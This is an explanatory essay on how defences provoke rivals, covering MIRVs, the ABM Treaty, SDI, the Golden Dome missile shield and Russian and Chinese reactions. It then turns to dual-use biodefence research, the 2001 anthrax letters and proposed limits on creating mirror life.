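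### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

In 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a large defensive missile through Moscow, and it later built a system of them around the city. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted to answer with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The American military had planned to use decoys, but these might not have fooled the defenders, whereas enough real warheads were certain to overwhelm them. *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a 1985 history from the National Academies, attributes the decision to develop MIRVs largely to the Moscow system. MIRVs also appealed because they let the United States cover more targets with the same number of missiles.

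But MIRVs made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses all 100 missiles to destroy 50 silos. With ten, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, after the two countries had agreed to limit missile defences, so the reaction to the Moscow system long outlasted the worry that had caused it.

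McNamara opposed a full American missile shield because the Soviet Union could defeat one for much less than it would cost to build. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union couldn't afford such a race, or that the United States could stay ahead in it. In September 1967, under pressure from Congress, McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin shield meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. In 1969 President Nixon kept the same equipment but renamed the system Safeguard and changed its main task to protecting some American missile silos and bomber bases.

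Defending silos is easier than defending cities. A defence that stops half the warheads aimed at 100 silos may save 50 missiles, but one that stops half the warheads aimed at cities leaves most of the cities in ruins. Defending silos should also alarm a rival less, because it helps a country to retaliate without shielding its people from retaliation. But the rival has to believe that the system will continue to protect only silos, and Safeguard kept the defence of the population against a small Chinese attack as a secondary task.

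The two governments began talks in November 1969, when both faced the prospect of expensive missile defences and an even more expensive race to build missiles that could overcome them. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side could defend two areas, a limit they later reduced to one. By 1975 the United States had shut down its only site because it had little military use on its own.

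Nixon's officials argued that paying for Safeguard would make the Soviet Union negotiate, and the timing of earlier events gives this some support. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was reluctant to limit defences. Nine months after the Sentinel announcement, his government said it was ready for talks. But the Soviet Union was also catching up in missiles, which made limits easier for it to accept.

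### Reagan's initiative and Nitze's criteria

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed replacing the threat of retaliation with a shield that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. According to a government account held by the Reagan Library (2025), his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme to find out whether such a shield could work.

In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's most experienced adviser on arms control, set conditions for building a missile shield. The defences had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). Time reported his warning that defences unable to withstand an attack would be "tempting targets". A country that relied on fragile satellites might fear losing them in the first minutes of a war, which would give both sides a reason to strike early.

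A defence is cost-effective at the margin if adding to it costs less than the attacker must spend to overcome the addition (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). An attacker facing such a defence loses money by continuing the race and has more reason to negotiate.

Nitze's conditions deal with the arms race better than with the fear of a first strike. A cheap, sturdy and effective shield would meet all three conditions and still greatly alarm a rival that didn't have one. Nitze therefore wanted the two countries to move towards defences together while making deep cuts in their missiles. The Soviet Union argued that this was inconsistent and that SDI would force it to build more missiles. In a note reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam admitted that combining SDI with deep cuts was "a difficult point in our own thinking".

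The two sides also disagreed about the cost of countering SDI. In January 1985 a Soviet source claimed that a highly efficient way to defeat SDI would cost only 1–2% as much as SDI. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that Soviet countermeasures would be more expensive, and probably less effective, than SDI's critics thought. The United States never built the shield, so neither estimate was tested in practice.

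SDI still affected negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their ballistic missiles, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory. The Soviet Union later dropped this condition and signed treaties that cut missiles while SDI research continued. A rival's alarm about a shield can therefore fade, especially as the shield seems less likely to work.

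### The American withdrawal and the Russian answer

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a shield against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons and presented them as a response. They included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo with a very long range. Interceptors designed to hit ballistic missiles in space can't stop either.

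At first, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do little harm. The United States and Russia agreed to further nuclear cuts in 2002 and again in the New START treaty of 2010. The American shield had only 44 long-range interceptors, while Russia kept about 1,500 warheads deployed, so Russia didn't need a nuclear torpedo to get past it. Putin may have wanted the torpedo and other new weapons partly for prestige.

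However, Russian officials worried about what the shield might become. According to the Congressional Research Service, they saw it as an open-ended effort to undermine Russia's ability to retaliate, and tried without success to get legally binding guarantees that it wasn't aimed at them. *Golden Dome for America*, an article by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, reports that Putin privately promised countermeasures as early as 2000. New weapons take many years to develop, so anyone who judged Russia's reaction by counting its warheads in 2010 would have seen a decline and missed the work under way.

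### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. The Pentagon now expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system that does roughly what Trump ordered at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon and the budget office may be costing different systems, since the Pentagon hasn't published its design.

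The most expensive part of CBO's version is a fleet of 7,800 satellites armed with interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the fleet would cost $743 billion and could stop up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. The fleet has to be so large because satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment.

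That is about $74 billion for each missile in such a volley. If the rival could launch 20 missiles at once from the same region, the United States would need roughly twice as many satellites. Even if each new missile and its silo cost the rival $500 million, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 150. Each satellite would last only five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, add that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective ways to counter the interceptors. Space-based interceptors therefore fail Nitze's test of cost by a wide margin, and probably his test of survivability, because satellites follow predictable paths.

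CBO expects that its version of the shield could deal with an attack by North Korea but that Russia or China could overwhelm it. It also says the shield might encourage a large attack, since a small one would fail. Lamb and Grego expect crises to become more automated and more prone to mistakes, because an interceptor in space has to hit a missile during the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning, which leaves people almost no time to decide.

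The Pentagon's plans have become more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that $18 billion of extra funding for next year is now unlikely. Guetlein has also said he won't go ahead with space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, already doubt that the country needs these interceptors, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*.

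### Russian and Chinese responses

Russia and China object most to the combination of a first strike and a missile shield. In a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike their nuclear forces first and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike" (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*). Later that month the Kremlin's spokesman sounded more relaxed, calling Golden Dome a "sovereign matter" for the United States (TRT World, *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*). By January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was calling it "highly provocative" (Fox News, *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*).

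Arms control has meanwhile weakened. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after it ended if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In May, Russia and China again condemned Golden Dome, and Russia supported China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks (TimesLIVE, *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia*, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

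These statements are weak evidence of fear, because both governments would gain from stopping Golden Dome whether or not it frightened them. Changes in their forces would be better evidence but are hard to attribute to the shield. CSIS expects Russia and China to speed up existing programmes. China was building hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, four years before Trump's order, and may see Golden Dome as proof that it was right to build them.

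### Limited shields and rivals who build anyway

A limited missile shield may threaten China's nuclear arsenal even if it doesn't threaten Russia's. Some supporters of missile defence argue that such a shield can stop a small arsenal without threatening a large one, which is partly true. If a first strike destroyed 85% of Russia's 1,500 deployed warheads, 225 would survive, and a shield that stopped 50 would make little difference. But China had only about 600 warheads in 2025. A strike that destroyed the same share would leave it with 90, and the shield would stop more than half of them.

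Even a small attack could involve many warheads. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each, and a single Russian submarine carries about 100 warheads. A shield that could stop an unauthorised launch by that submarine could also stop all 90 of China's surviving warheads. The United States could tell China that the shield was meant only for accidental launches, but China would have to trust that promise in a war.

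Other supporters say that Russia and China would have built up their forces anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents the American shield as a response to their growing arsenals. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* calls Golden Dome a further step in decades of American work on missile defence, and says Russia and China have been building defences too. But Liang notes that neither country has announced plans for a large shield over its whole territory. Russia's investments mainly protect its leaders, command centres and nuclear forces, which helps it retaliate.

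If a rival would build just as many missiles without the shield, the shield doesn't make the race worse, but it becomes less useful as the rival's arsenal grows. The argument therefore supports a small shield against North Korea better than a large one against China. In the earlier version of Richardson's equations, a defence increased the rival's arsenal only if the rival's alarm passed a threshold. A published limit on the number of interceptors might keep the alarm below it.

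### Studying a weapon by making one

An interceptor is easy to tell from a nuclear warhead, but defensive biological work can be hard to tell from weapons work, because researchers may need a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it. Some governments also do threat assessment, which can mean making or imitating a weapon to learn what an attacker could do. The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep germs if they can justify the types and quantities for protection. Whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can therefore depend on its purpose, which outsiders can't see.

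In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, with no dangerous germs in it. In another, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and set up a small factory to see whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The factory made only harmless microbes. The third was a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

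The American government considered all three projects defensive and legal. Critics replied that the convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs but not weapons, since the convention bans any device designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The government's view was that a copy built for a test isn't designed for hostile purposes, while critics considered a working germ bomb a weapon whatever its purpose. The critics' reading is easier to enforce, because inspectors can recognise a bomb more easily than they can determine why it was built.

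Secrecy added to the suspicion. The United States hadn't mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange, and in July 2001 it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. The Soviet Union had hidden its own weapons programme behind civilian research, so other governments had good reason to doubt a country that explained a secret project only after newspapers had revealed it.

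Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has an offensive programme, and then discovers that the rival has secretly built a germ bomb. If 80% of offensive programmes and 5% of purely defensive ones would secretly build such a bomb, the government should now think there is a 64% chance that its rival's programme is offensive. If 40% of defensive programmes would build one, the chance is only 18%. So if defensive programmes routinely build weapons in secret to assess threats, each project causes less alarm, but a real weapons programme also becomes harder to recognise.

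### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the newspaper's report, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI thought he might have wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme.

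The case against Ivins never went to trial, and the FBI had first spent years investigating another scientist, whom it later cleared. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's care, but that the science alone couldn't prove it. The Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI's statistical methods in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material without anyone noticing.

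Ivins's guilt is less certain than the anthrax's connection to defence research. American defence scientists had worked with this strain for years and shared it with other laboratories. Even if Ivins was innocent, the sender probably got the strain directly or indirectly through that research.

The government responded by spending far more on biodefence, which led many more people to work with dangerous germs. If each of them had a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the germs in a given year, the chance of an attack each year would be about 1% with 1,000 such people and almost 10% with 10,000. A large programme therefore has to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. Vaccines and drugs that also work against natural diseases may well do that. Copying weapons is harder to justify, because knowing how well a weapon works protects people only if someone then develops a defence against it.

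### Mirror life

HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* recounts that in December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on their colleagues not to create mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade and a large investment.

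The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and immune systems often can't recognise mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering their defences. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. Several of the scientists who signed a warning about mirror organisms had previously hoped to create them, but changed their minds after studying the dangers.

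The danger of mirror bacteria is uncertain because none exist to study. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients. British government science advisers have also suggested that its structure could make infecting ordinary cells harder, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026).

The scientists published a 299-page technical report with their warning, and judged that countermeasures would probably not be enough. Drugs or vaccines might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants at risk, or remove the bacterium once it had spread through soil and water. Laboratory containment wouldn't be reliable either. HuffPost Greece quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, as saying that absolute biological containment doesn't exist.

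It is less clear whether scientists should work on countermeasures anyway. They could develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, or study how the immune system responds to single mirror molecules, without creating a mirror organism. But fully testing a treatment would require the bacteria themselves, and some of the work leading up to such a test would make them easier to build.

Suppose a countermeasure would prevent a tenth of the harm. Research on it does more harm than good if it raises the chance that someone creates and releases mirror life by more than about a ninth, for example from 1% to 1.2%. If the countermeasure would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the research would be worthwhile unless it made a release ten times as likely. The scientists expected countermeasures to be weak, so by their own judgement, only research that would help very little with building the organism is worthwhile.

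Countries give up unusually little by not making mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would endanger the country that made it and wouldn't protect it from a rival's, so governments have no reason to match a rival. But a single laboratory could cause the disaster, and the research is hard to separate from useful work. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and almost nobody wants to ban them. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the science writer Tom Ireland (2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though, as Glass put it, "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it would be a terrible idea.

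*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a complete ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, while others want heavy restrictions. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and in September experts met in Singapore to discuss the risks and possible rules. Proposals include refusing to fund the work, screening orders for synthetic DNA and unusual biochemical components, and limiting the help that AI systems can give. There is still no binding international ban, and progress in AI and synthetic biology is making mirror life easier to create.
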